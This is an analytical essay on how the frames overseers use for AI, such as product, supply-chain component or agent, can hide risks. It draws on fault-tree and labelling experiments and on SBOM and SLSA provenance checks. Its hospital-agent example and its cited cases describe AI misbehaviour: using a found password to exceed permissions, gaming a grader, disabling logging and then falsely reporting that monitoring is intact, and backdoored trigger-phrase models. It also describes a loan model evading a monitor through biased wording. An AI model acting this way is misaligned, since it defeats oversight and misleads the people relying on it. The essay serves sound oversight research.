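# Which AI risks go unseen when AI is overseen as a product or a supply-chain component

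## How a way of seeing AI can hide a risk

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking an AI system on behalf of other people. A hospital's purchasing office does it before signing a contract. Auditors, regulators and insurers do it while the system is in use, and courts and accident investigators do it after something has gone wrong. The word "overseer" covers all of them.

Most overseers start with a frame, a working picture of what AI is, and use it to decide what to list, test and record. In the supply-chain frame, AI is an assembly of supplied parts, so the overseer looks for a compromised part or a bad supplier. An engineer may use the component frame, in which AI is a stack of parts whose failures can be analysed one at a time. In the product frame, AI is a good on the market, and a risk is a defect for which its maker is responsible. In the agent frame, AI acts on goals,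 so the overseer borrows methods used to supervise employees, company insiders or legal representatives. The digitalisation scholar Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that the way people talk about AI influences how they design, deploy and regulate it. For overseers, the narrower worry is that a frame may help them find one kind of risk but miss another.

### From model to deployed system

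An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules engineers write by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs score well on examples. On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces text. An AI agent puts such a model inside ordinary software that carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as searching a site, editing a file or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them partly independently, using tools when a goal calls for them.

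AI products differ greatly in how much the model's output controls what the program does. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of this control. At the first, the output has no effect on the program's next step. At the second, it determines which of a programmer's predefined paths the program takes. At the third, it determines which tool the program uses and with what inputs, and at the fourth, whether the program continues and with which step. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used a practical cut-off to select the 30 products in their catalogue, all on the market at the end of 2025. A product qualified if it could handle loosely worded instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer, and do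 most of a job without continuous direction.

A deployed system is the agent in a particular place, with the permissions, data, tools and people around it. Suppose a hospital buys an agent to maintain its appointment and patient-record software. Vendor A trained the model, and Vendor B wrote the agent software around it. Outside firms run the tool servers, which are programs the agent uses to look up documentation or open repair tickets. The hospital keeps its source code in its own repository and gives the agent permission to change that code.

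No one in this arrangement sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar split at HubSpot, a business-software company whose customers set up agents on its platform. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. The researchers warn that documents covering only the model can give buyers and regulators false assurance, because an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also affect its safety. Only four of the 30 products they studied came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

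### Parts, design or aims

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) showed that what we can predict about a system depends on how we describe it. His example was a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could use the laws of nature to trace the electricity through the machine, which Dennett called the physical stance. This is impractical for playing chess, but it is the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction, such as the machine doing nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the player ignores the circuitry and follows the program, assuming that every functional part works, so the prediction fails if something breaks.

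By 1971, the best chess machines were already so complex that even their own designers could not predict their moves from the design. They could only work out the most rational move, given the goal of winning, the rules and the information available to the machine. This approach is called the intentional stance. Its predictions fail where the design has a weakness, or where the person predicting is wrong about the machine's goals or information.

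Dennett matched the physical stance towards a chess computer to the repairman, the design stance to the redesigner, and the intentional stance to the opponent. If the computer wins a game, the repairman will find every component sound, and the redesigner will find that the program ran as written. Both are right, but neither could have warned the opponent, because a checkmate is not a malfunction. Similarly, an overseer who describes an AI system only as parts, or only as a design, will expect harm to come from a breakage or a departure from specification. Those terms make it hard even to describe harm from a system that works well towards something the overseer did not want.

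Seeing an AI model as an opponent also has a drawback. A chess player knows the opponent's goal because the rules set it, but an overseer has to guess what objective a model has learned in training, and may mistake a mere habit for a purpose.

None of this requires the machine to have a mind. Dennett held that the predictions are the same whether we speak of a computer's beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that behaviour that invites talk of intentions is not evidence that a system has them. The words "choose" and "pursue" need only be shorthand for computational processes, which is how Staufer and colleagues use them.

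### The passive-tool assumption

Much oversight of technology relies on the passive-tool assumption, which people rarely state. It combines two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. Traceability is the claim that a system does only what its makers, users or attackers cause it to do. Constancy is the claim that it behaves the same in use as under test, whether or not anyone is watching.

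Traceability here means that each harm results from a particular instruction, design decision, mistake or attack that someone could find in the records of what people did. The looser claim, that everything an AI system does leads back to the people who built it and switched it on, can't be refuted and so doesn't help an investigator. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Leicht describes how the product frame depends on the narrower claim. If a person misuses a product, the harm is that person's fault; if the person uses it as advertised and harm follows, the fault is the developer's. Leicht expects this way of assigning fault to fail as agents gain autonomy, for instance when one agent serves many users or works from instructions too vague to make it anyone's proxy.

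An overseer can test a system once and rely on the result afterwards if the system keeps behaving the same way. That is safe to assume of a bridge. But a model may have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. If it does, a test that finds no problems may show only how the model behaves in tests.

Neither claim implies the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Constancy fails because a test without the phrase finds nothing, yet the misconduct can be traced directly to the people who trained the models. The opposite case is an agent that overrides file locks in every test and on every working day, though no one told it to. Its behavior is constant, but the misconduct can't be traced directly to anyone.

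Margaryan defends the view that AI is a tool, and reserves agency for beings that act with forethought and intention. Someone can agree and still doubt the assumption that a test of an AI system predicts how it will behave a few days later.

### Three kinds of failure

An agentic failure is harm caused by actions that a system chose while carrying out a task and that nobody told or allowed it to take. For example, a manager asks an agent to find a meeting room for ten o'clock. Every room is full, so the agent cancels a colleague's booking. The agent was pursuing the manager's goal, but nobody had authorised it to cancel the booking.

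A goal-directed failure is harm that occurs across many tasks because an AI system learned a different objective in training from the one intended. Suppose a shop trains a customer-service agent on satisfaction ratings, and the agent learns to please customers. It promises delivery dates the warehouse can't meet and tells a parent that an untested toy is safe. Correcting its answers about delivery wouldn't stop it from calling untested toys safe.

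Such an objective is hard to detect, as an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) shows. Researchers lead a model to believe that its grader rewards one style of code over another, and the model switches style. It may be seeking the grader's reward, or it may equally have inferred that the user wants that style. To tell which, researchers can give the model conflicting beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the user wants, then see which belief its behaviour follows.

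In a deceptive failure, the system misreports what it did, or behaves differently when it judges that someone is testing it. For example, an agent might report that last night's backup ran when it never started one. This definition is based on conduct and is deliberately wider than what Smith and colleagues call strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring something about. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A false backup report might come from a bluff, a trained reflex or plain error, and the backup is missing in every case. The cause matters more for fixing the failure. Smith and colleagues expect that developers can measure and train away a simpler fault such as flattery, while a strategic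 deceiver might work against the measurement itself.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to assess loan applications by writing a summary, which a second copy of the model used to make the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model ended up describing applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model had therefore learned an objective nobody should want, and it had also defeated a check. It is unclear whether this involved anything like a plan to conceal. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, but think that finding out would take further investigation.

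### Four test failures at the hospital

Four things can now go wrong with the hospital's maintenance agent.

| Test failure | What happens | Kind | Effect on the passive-tool assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Access workaround | The agent has to install an update by Monday but lacks permission to change the protected code. It finds an engineer's password in an old settings file, uses it and finishes the job. | Agentic | Traceability fails: nobody told it to use the password. |
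| (b) Playing to the grader | Vendor A's training taught the model to satisfy its grader instead of writing working code. Repair after repair passes the hospital's automatic tests and then fails on real patient records. | Goal-directed | Both claims fail: nobody chose this objective, and test results do not carry over to use. |
| (c) False monitoring report | One of the agent's changes switches off the program that logs its actions. When an engineer asks, the agent reports that monitoring is intact. | Deceptive | Traceability fails, and the hospital can no longer check constancy. |
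| (d) Tampered dependency | An outsider slips malicious code into a free software package on which the hospital's programs rely. The agent installs the package, as its instructions require. | Attack through a supplier | Both claims hold. |

The access workaround and the false report are realistic. OpenAI writes of reducing a model's tendency to "take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that removed its monitor and then denied doing so.

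The tampered dependency serves as an experimental control because supply-chain checks are designed to find this kind of problem. If a procedure misses all four failures, a weak procedure or a short-staffed office could explain that as well as any frame could. If it catches the tampered dependency but misses the other three, the frame may be the cause. The tampered dependency also tests the agent frame. A supervisor who watches only the agent's conduct may notice nothing wrong when the agent installs the package, because the agent is doing what the hospital asked.

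### Where a risk drops out of sight, and why

We can ask the same four questions about any checking procedure, from a supplier questionnaire to a lawsuit: what goes in, what the overseer examines, what comes out, and where the procedure fails.

A break can be a missing category, where the risk is not on the list at all. The hospital's risk register has headings for data breaches, outages and supplier insolvency, but none for an agent that exceeds its permissions. With a missing test, the risk is on the list but no check would detect it. The register mentions faulty code, but the only check on code is the kind of automatic test that the model has learned to satisfy. With missing evidence, the traces lie outside what the overseer inspects. The engineer reads the agent's report but never opens the log server, where the gap in the logs would reveal the problem. There may also be a missing owner,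 when nobody is responsible for looking. Vendor A answers for the model, vendor B for the agent software and the hospital for its permissions, but nobody answers for how these behave in combination. Staufer and colleagues see responsibility divided in this way across the market for agents generally.

These four describe where the gap lies, but they don't establish that a frame caused it, and there are more ordinary explanations. The overseer may have seen the risk and judged it small, in which case the register should list it with a low score. There may also be no good test for the risk. Smith and colleagues argue that this is true of strategic deception, because researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test a deception detector, and they lack them. If that is right, a hospital that demanded such a detector from vendor B could not tell whether it worked,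 however the hospital thought about AI. The overseer may also lack the incentive or the authority to look. Leicht points out that product regulation does not cover models that a developer uses only in-house, so an official working under such rules could understand the danger and still have no power to inspect them.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a risk goes unreported because of how overseers see AI or for some other reason. In the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, vendors of agents for business use define safety mainly as compliance and data security, and 69 of the 104 safety entries for their products are blank for lack of public information. This pattern would appear if overseers saw AI as a product or a supplier's component, but also if firms tested thoroughly in private and saw nothing to gain from publishing the tests. Because the catalogue relies on public documents,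 it can't show which explanation is right. Isolating the effect of framing requires comparing two overseers who have the same system, information, tests, incentives and powers but see AI differently. If only one of them then lists the access workaround, the difference in framing is the most likely explanation.

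## Experiments on how lists and labels change what people notice

Since the 1970s, researchers have run experiments that come close to isolating the effect of framing, though with broken-down cars and budget documents rather than AI audits. Some gave people a list of possible problems with part of it missing. Others kept the task the same and changed only the description of who or what had done the work.

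### A car that won't start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. These branches divided into more specific causes, like a weak battery or too little fuel. A seventh heading, "all other problems", covered whatever the tree left out.

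Ninety-three college students saw the full tree, 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Each student had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divide them among the headings on their own sheet. The instructions included a warning that the main headings probably didn't cover every possibility.

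Someone who still had the missing branches in mind would add those branches' share of delays to "all other problems". Students given the full tree attributed 39% of delays to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students given the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

We can express the shortfall as a transfer ratio, T:

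T = (rise in "all other problems") ÷ (share of the removed branches in the full tree)

A T of 1 means that people forgot nothing. For these students, T is (14.0 − 7.8) ÷ 39.0, or about 0.16. They put only about a sixth of the delays that belonged to the missing branches under "other" and spread the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did better. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group put 6% under "other". The second put 21.5% there, when it should have put 44.1%, which gives a T of 0.41. Retellings often credit the mechanics with half the increase they should have made, but that figure comes from dividing 21.5 by 44.1, which counts the six percentage points that were under "other" even with the full tree.

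| Group and missing branches | Share of missing branches in full tree | "Other" in full tree | "Other" if nobody forgot anything | "Other" as estimated | T | T if people forgot the branches completely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 39.0% | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 53.3% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
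| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 38.1% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The last column is there because T doesn't fall to zero even when people forget the missing branches completely. The answers have to add up to 100, so a person who never thought of starters, ignition or vandalism would scale up every remaining heading, including "other". For the first group of students, scaling up gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "other". The students actually answered 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%, which is almost exactly what they would have answered if they had forgotten the missing branches completely.

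Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive as lay persons". That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics scored well above the level expected from complete forgetting, though the exact figure could easily change with groups of only 13 and 16 people. Even so, the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

A second study found the same pattern. More worryingly, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. They had left the missing causes out of the total as well as the breakdown. Cutting large sections of the tree also had little effect on how complete people judged it to be.

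The hospital's risk committee, working from a full register, might expect 30 of every 100 incidents to come from the maintenance agent's own conduct and 5 from "other". If someone deletes the headings on the agent's conduct, "other" should rise to 35. But if the committee behaves like the first group of students, it will raise "other" only to about 10 and assign the remaining 25 incidents to data breaches, outages and suppliers. It would then pay more attention to the tampered dependency than before, and hardly any to the access workaround.

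However, the experiment doesn't show which tree gave the better estimates, because it compares the two groups' guesses with each other and not with a count of real breakdowns. The students with the short tree may have forgotten about ignition faults, but the students with the long tree may also have overrated them because they saw them listed. Slovic and colleagues describe this second effect elsewhere in the chapter. Talking about an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA came to regret raising the remote danger of contamination by new organisms, because public debate soon treated it as real. A register with six separate headings for AI deception might likewise lead a hospital committee to overrate that risk. The fault-tree results are good evidence that a list steers attention, but a longer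 list isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Why "all other problems" stays small

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The words "ignition system" bring faults to mind in a way that "all other problems" does not. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation against two others. The first was ambiguity. The boundaries between headings are unclear, so a person who remembers an ignition fault may file it under "engine". The second was credibility, or people's trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. To isolate the effect of availability, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately observed people coming up with causes.

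Each cause would need a different remedy. If the problem is availability, the register needs more prompts. If it is ambiguity, the register needs tighter definitions, since a committee could reasonably file the hospital agent's tailoring of its work to the grader under "faulty code" and consider it covered. Credibility would be the most awkward cause for professionals, because a template from a standards body or a regulator carries more authority than a psychologist's handout, and its readers may have less reason to ask what is missing.

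Slovic and colleagues found a strong availability effect outside fault trees when they asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. The typical estimate was about 5,600 for homicide and 3,300 for stomach cancer, but the real figures were about 18,900 and 95,100. A newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 homicide deaths over the months the researchers sampled, and none from stomach cancer. Across all the causes, people's estimates followed newspaper coverage closely, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. The researchers noted that newspapers might instead be covering what readers already consider important. In either case, an overseer who learns about AI failures mainly from the news will recall some kinds much more easily than others.

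Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. In another experiment, people who came up with only a few causes of failure gave "other" a larger share than people who came up with many. Finding many causes felt hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that such causes were rare. In two more experiments, this happened to people who knew relatively little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

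That result matters for workshops where everyone has to think of more risks, a popular way to fill gaps in a risk register. These workshops may work well for AI engineers, but a purchasing team that struggles to name a tenth way for an AI agent to go wrong could end up less worried than before.

### Accident investigators and their manuals

An accident investigator already knows what failed, but the cause can still be missing from the investigator's list. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Each manual rests on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents come from chains of cause and effect, sometimes several together, and the factors they covered were generally people, technology, organisation and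 information.

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel concluded that the causes an accident investigation finds reflect the model of accidents it started with, a principle their paper's title calls "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". They added a second principle, "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", because the causes in the report typically become the list of things to fix.

An investigator using this type of manual to examine the hospital agent's false monitoring report could record under "technology" that the logging program was off, and under "people" that an engineer accepted the agent's word without checking the server. Both findings would be correct. The hospital would switch the logging back on and remind its engineers to check, but nobody would ask whether the agent had also misreported its backups.

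An investigator may not realise that their method relies on a model, and so may find it hard to correct for the model's assumptions. In a 2019 article for the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), Hollnagel and Macleod write that the models behind investigation methods are rarely visible or openly acknowledged.

This evidence is weaker than the fault-tree evidence in one respect. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined manuals, but they didn't give the same accident to two teams with different manuals and compare the reports. It is plausible that a manual's assumptions affect what an investigator finds, but they didn't measure this. Investigators' own views also vary. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators from healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, respondents differed in how far they saw the "human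 factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. They also described staffing as rather scarce, and an overworked investigator may miss a cause that the manual mentions. Data from risk analyses and audits were underused too.

*A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) defines a blind spot as an issue that investigators systematically fail to address, and traces it either to gaps in the method or to the pressures of work while using it. Blind spots can arise even in organisations with exceptional safety records. In AI oversight, more staff would help with work pressure, but a larger team using the same manual would still leave out anything the manual omits.

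### When the software becomes a colleague

Labels influence people more subtly than lists do, because they remove nothing from view. Several 2026 publications reported that people check an AI system's work less carefully when their company calls it an employee. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reported that they caught 18% fewer errors. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gave the same figure, from a study of more than 1,200 managers. Fortune (2026) also reported that people found fewer errors in a document when they believed an AI employee had written it.

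For the experiment in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to a second session, which 857 completed. Of those, 813 passed an attention check.

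Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budget reports. Only the introduction differed between the three randomly assigned groups. The first group read that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used. The second read that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The third read that they came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

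Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) and recall (the share of the errors that the manager caught). They also asked managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system. Managers could also ask for an additional reviewer, which earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most.

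| Effect of the "AI employee" label, compared with "AI tool" | All managers | No AI agents on the company's charts | AI agents on the company's charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review score (F1) | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Managers asking for a second reviewer when it could cost them | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
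| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass's summary for an MIT research group, reports this correctly. The drop appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. In that group the average score with the tool label was 0.44, so a drop of 0.069 is about 16%. The widely quoted 18% probably describes the same managers. Their recall fell by about 19%, and the shifts in responsibility that Kropp and colleagues report, 9 points away from the manager and 8 towards the AI, match this group's results, not the full sample's.

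The result for the smaller group is also less certain because it rests on few managers. If 23% of the managers who finished came from such organisations, each label had only about 60 of them. The difference between the two kinds of organisation was 0.084 on the F1 scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, which nearly includes zero. Managers were also not randomly assigned to companies with AI on the organisation chart. Those companies were larger on average and more often in technology, and their managers were more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but some other difference between the companies might.

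Their explanation is that a label has to be believable before it changes anything. ALEX-3 is role-play to a manager whose company has never had an AI colleague, but a manager who already sees such names on the organization chart has practice in handing over responsibility. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made the mistake.

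Managers in these same companies didn't score lower when they believed that the human Alex had written the drafts, so having a subordinate doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drop. Wiles and colleagues infer that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a person. They hold it responsible as they might a colleague, although nobody can discipline it, dock its pay or sue it.

Wiles told HCAMag that the managers who asked more often for a second reviewer were "kicking it down the road". But the payments rewarded managers for asking when they had done badly. Among managers with AI on their charts, the decision whether to ask was right by that standard about 17 percentage points more often with the AI-employee label than with the tool label. Part of this difference is automatic, since managers who catch fewer errors have more reason to ask for help. A careful second reviewer would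 still recover some of what the first one missed, but the request would achieve little if the second reviewer also considered the work to be ALEX-3's responsibility.

For oversight, this is the clearest experimental sign of a drawback to the agent frame, at least in the workplace. The drawback is a missing owner, because the label shifted responsibility towards something that can't bear it. But the experiment doesn't show that managers overlooked any category of risk. The errors were all flaws in the documents, so it didn't test whether managers would notice ALEX-3 opening a payroll file without permission or claiming to have checked figures that it hadn't. A manager who thinks of the system as a tool may read every line of a budget and still never ask how the system produced the numbers.

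### Would AI auditors do any better?

Most people in the fault-tree studies were students. Unlike them, AI auditors have weeks rather than minutes, can consult colleagues, and can inspect the system. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were closer to real overseers, because reviewing documents was part of their job. But even with the tool label, they caught only about 41% of the errors in the time they had.

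The mechanics are the most useful comparison for AI auditors. They had spent years repairing the faults that the researchers removed from the tree, yet they moved less than half of the missing share to "other". An AI auditor may know software thoroughly but never have dealt with a model that learned the wrong objective in training. Without that experience, the auditor might do no better than a student when the heading for that problem is missing.

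Specialists have also missed whole routes to disaster in real systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. They also mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. These cases were picked because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts miss such routes, but they do show that experts can miss them even when the stakes are high.

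The students' task also differed from an auditor's. The students estimated shares, and they could have corrected their answers at any time by remembering more. An auditor uses a list to decide which logs to request and which tests to run, and remembering a missed log after the audit won't recover it. Lists may therefore cause more harm in an audit than in the laboratory, but none of these experiments measured that.

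None of them tested AI auditors either, or counted which risks people chose to check. An experiment that did both could borrow the design of Wiles and colleagues. Two groups of auditors would receive files on the hospital's maintenance agent with identical permissions, logs and contracts. One group's file would describe it as a software product from vendor B, and the other's would describe it as an agent acting on the hospital's behalf. Each auditor would write down what to test before approval.

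If describing AI as a product makes auditors overlook agentic and deceptive failures, the first group should list the access workaround and the false monitoring report less often than the second group, but the tampered dependency just as often. If describing it as an agent makes auditors overlook supply-chain failures, the second group should leave out the tampered dependency more often than the first. A third group could get the product description along with a register listing all four failures. If those auditors identified problems in the agent's conduct as well as the second group did, adding headings to the register would be enough, and overseers could go on calling AI a product. Recruitment would be hard. Wiles and colleagues recruited hundreds of managers and still had only about 60 per label in the group that mattered, and AI auditors are much harder to find than managers.

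## Supply-chain checks: origin records and bills of materials

Overseers who see AI as an assembly of supplied parts also use a bill of materials. In manufacturing, this is a list of the parts that go into a product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, many of which usually come from outside the company that sells it. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

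Governments have begun to standardise these lists. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners released minimum elements for AI bills of materials. The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), but may help organisations comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. A month later, agencies from several countries published CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). These elements apply to all software, but CISA says AI systems may need more.

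### From parts list to blocked package

Suppose one of the hospital's programs relies on a free package for handling dates. A supply-chain check on that package has five steps:

1. The hospital lists the parts. A scanner goes through the program's files and notes each component's name, version and supplier.
2. It records each part's provenance, meaning who published it, from which source code, and on what system they built it.
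3. It verifies that the file it received is the one the publisher released. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key. The hospital recomputes the hash and checks the signature.
4. It matches the list against public databases of known flaws, where each entry names the affected versions.
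5. It acts on any match by updating, removing or blocking the package.

Each step can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners who secure software supply chains. They described a constant stream of alerts and conflicting signals from different scanners, and many were unsure how to apply the main provenance standard. Their teams usually investigated a component only after a scanner had flagged it, by which time it was already in use. They also worried about the ready-made machines on which GitHub builds their software, because they couldn't always tell what was installed on them.

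The fourth step suits AI models worst. Someone has to discover a flaw, describe it and tie it to particular versions before a database can list it. This works for the software around a model. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) cites 99 numbered flaws reported in 2025 that involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It is much harder to write such an entry for a model's tendency to cut corners.

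### What an attestation proves

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the provenance standard that confused the practitioners. It relies on attestations, which are signed statements about past events. A build attestation identifies a finished file by its hash and names the source code and build system that produced it. At SLSA's first build level, this information only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep its signing keys away from the code it is building.

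Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false or leave out relevant facts.

The email tool postmark-mcp shows how malicious code could pass an origin check. Lotfi and Karim recount that it behaved correctly for fifteen releases, until one added line began copying every outgoing email to an attacker. The tool reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. If the usual publisher added that line and released the new version in the usual way, every signature would have been valid.

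Developers can also treat training like a software build and sign a record of what went into it. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a tool called AIBoMGen that does this, recording a model's datasets and computing environment during training. But an overseer learns less from such a record than from one for ordinary software. An engineer with enough patience can work out what a program will do by reading its source code, while nobody can yet tell from a list of datasets and training settings which objective a model will learn.

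### Fields for autonomy and safety

The two widely used formats for these records are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, and its version 3.0.1 specification (SPDX, 2024) includes an AI section. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX. CycloneDX describes a model through a model card, a standard summary of what the model is and how well it performs. The card has three parts: model parameters, quantitative analysis and considerations (HexDocs, *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*). HexDocs' *API reference* lists the headings within them.

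| Subject | SPDX 3.0.1 AI fields | CycloneDX 1.7 model card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How developers built the model | Type of model, hyperparameters (training settings), information about training, data preprocessing | Training approach, datasets, inputs and outputs |
| Use and limits | Domain, information about the application, limitations | Use cases, technical limitations |
| Performance | Metrics, decision thresholds, explainability | Performance metrics |
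| Data protection, fairness and compliance | Use of sensitive personal information, standards compliance | Ethical considerations, fairness assessments |
| Energy | Energy consumption | Environmental considerations |
| Autonomy | Autonomy type | No heading of its own |
| Safety | Safety risk assessment | No heading of its own |

SPDX has fields for autonomy and safety, so supply-chain records can capture some information about both. Version 3.0.1 is still in use. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that features might change. A tool announced in October in SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) still generates 3.0.1 records.

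However, the two fields hold very little information. The autonomy field accepts "yes", "no" or "no assertion", and the specification explains it in two ways that can conflict. According to the summary, the field indicates whether a system can take a decision or action without human involvement. The hospital's agent reads files and runs commands by itself, so the answer is "yes". But according to the value definitions, "no" is correct if a human is involved in any of the system's decisions. If the hospital's engineers approve some of the agent's changes, vendor B could defend either answer.

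SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* field allows four risk levels, from "serious" to "low". These come from an EU method for assessing general product safety, so this part of the supply-chain record uses the product frame's idea of risk. A "medium" rating could refer to leaked patient records, an agent that exceeds its permissions, or both.

All 15 AI fields are also optional. A supplier has to enter the model's name, version, release date, download location, purpose and licences, but can leave the autonomy and safety fields blank and still conform to the specification. The compulsory entries reflect SPDX's origins as a format for tracking software licences.

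### A bill of materials for the hospital's agent

A short record for the maintenance agent might contain the following.

| Part | Supplier | Main entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, version 4.2 | Vendor A | Release date, licence, hash. Training: "trial and error on programming tasks, scored by automatic tests". Metric: passes 94% of test repairs. Autonomy: "no". Safety risk: "medium". Limitations: blank |
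| Training data | Vendor A | "Public code repositories and licensed manuals". Sensitive personal information: "no" |
| Agent software, version 2.0 | Vendor B | Hash, source repository, signed build attestation |
| Documentation and ticket servers | Two outside firms | Supplier, address and version of each |
| Date-handling package, version 3.1 | Volunteer maintainers | Hash, source repository, publisher's signature |

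The hospital can verify some of these entries itself. But if vendor A runs the model on its own servers, the hospital never receives the weights, so it cannot verify their hash.

This record is best suited to catching the tampered dependency, but which check catches it depends on how the outsider got in. If the outsider replaced the file on a download site, the hash won't match and the installation stops. If they stole the publisher's password and uploaded a version built on their own computer, the package will lack an attestation from the usual build service, and a hospital that requires one will refuse it. If they slipped malicious code into the package's source before a normal release, the package will pass all of these checks, and the hospital will learn of the problem only when someone else reports it. The list is still useful then, because it lets the hospital find within minutes every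 program that contains the package, instead of searching system by system.

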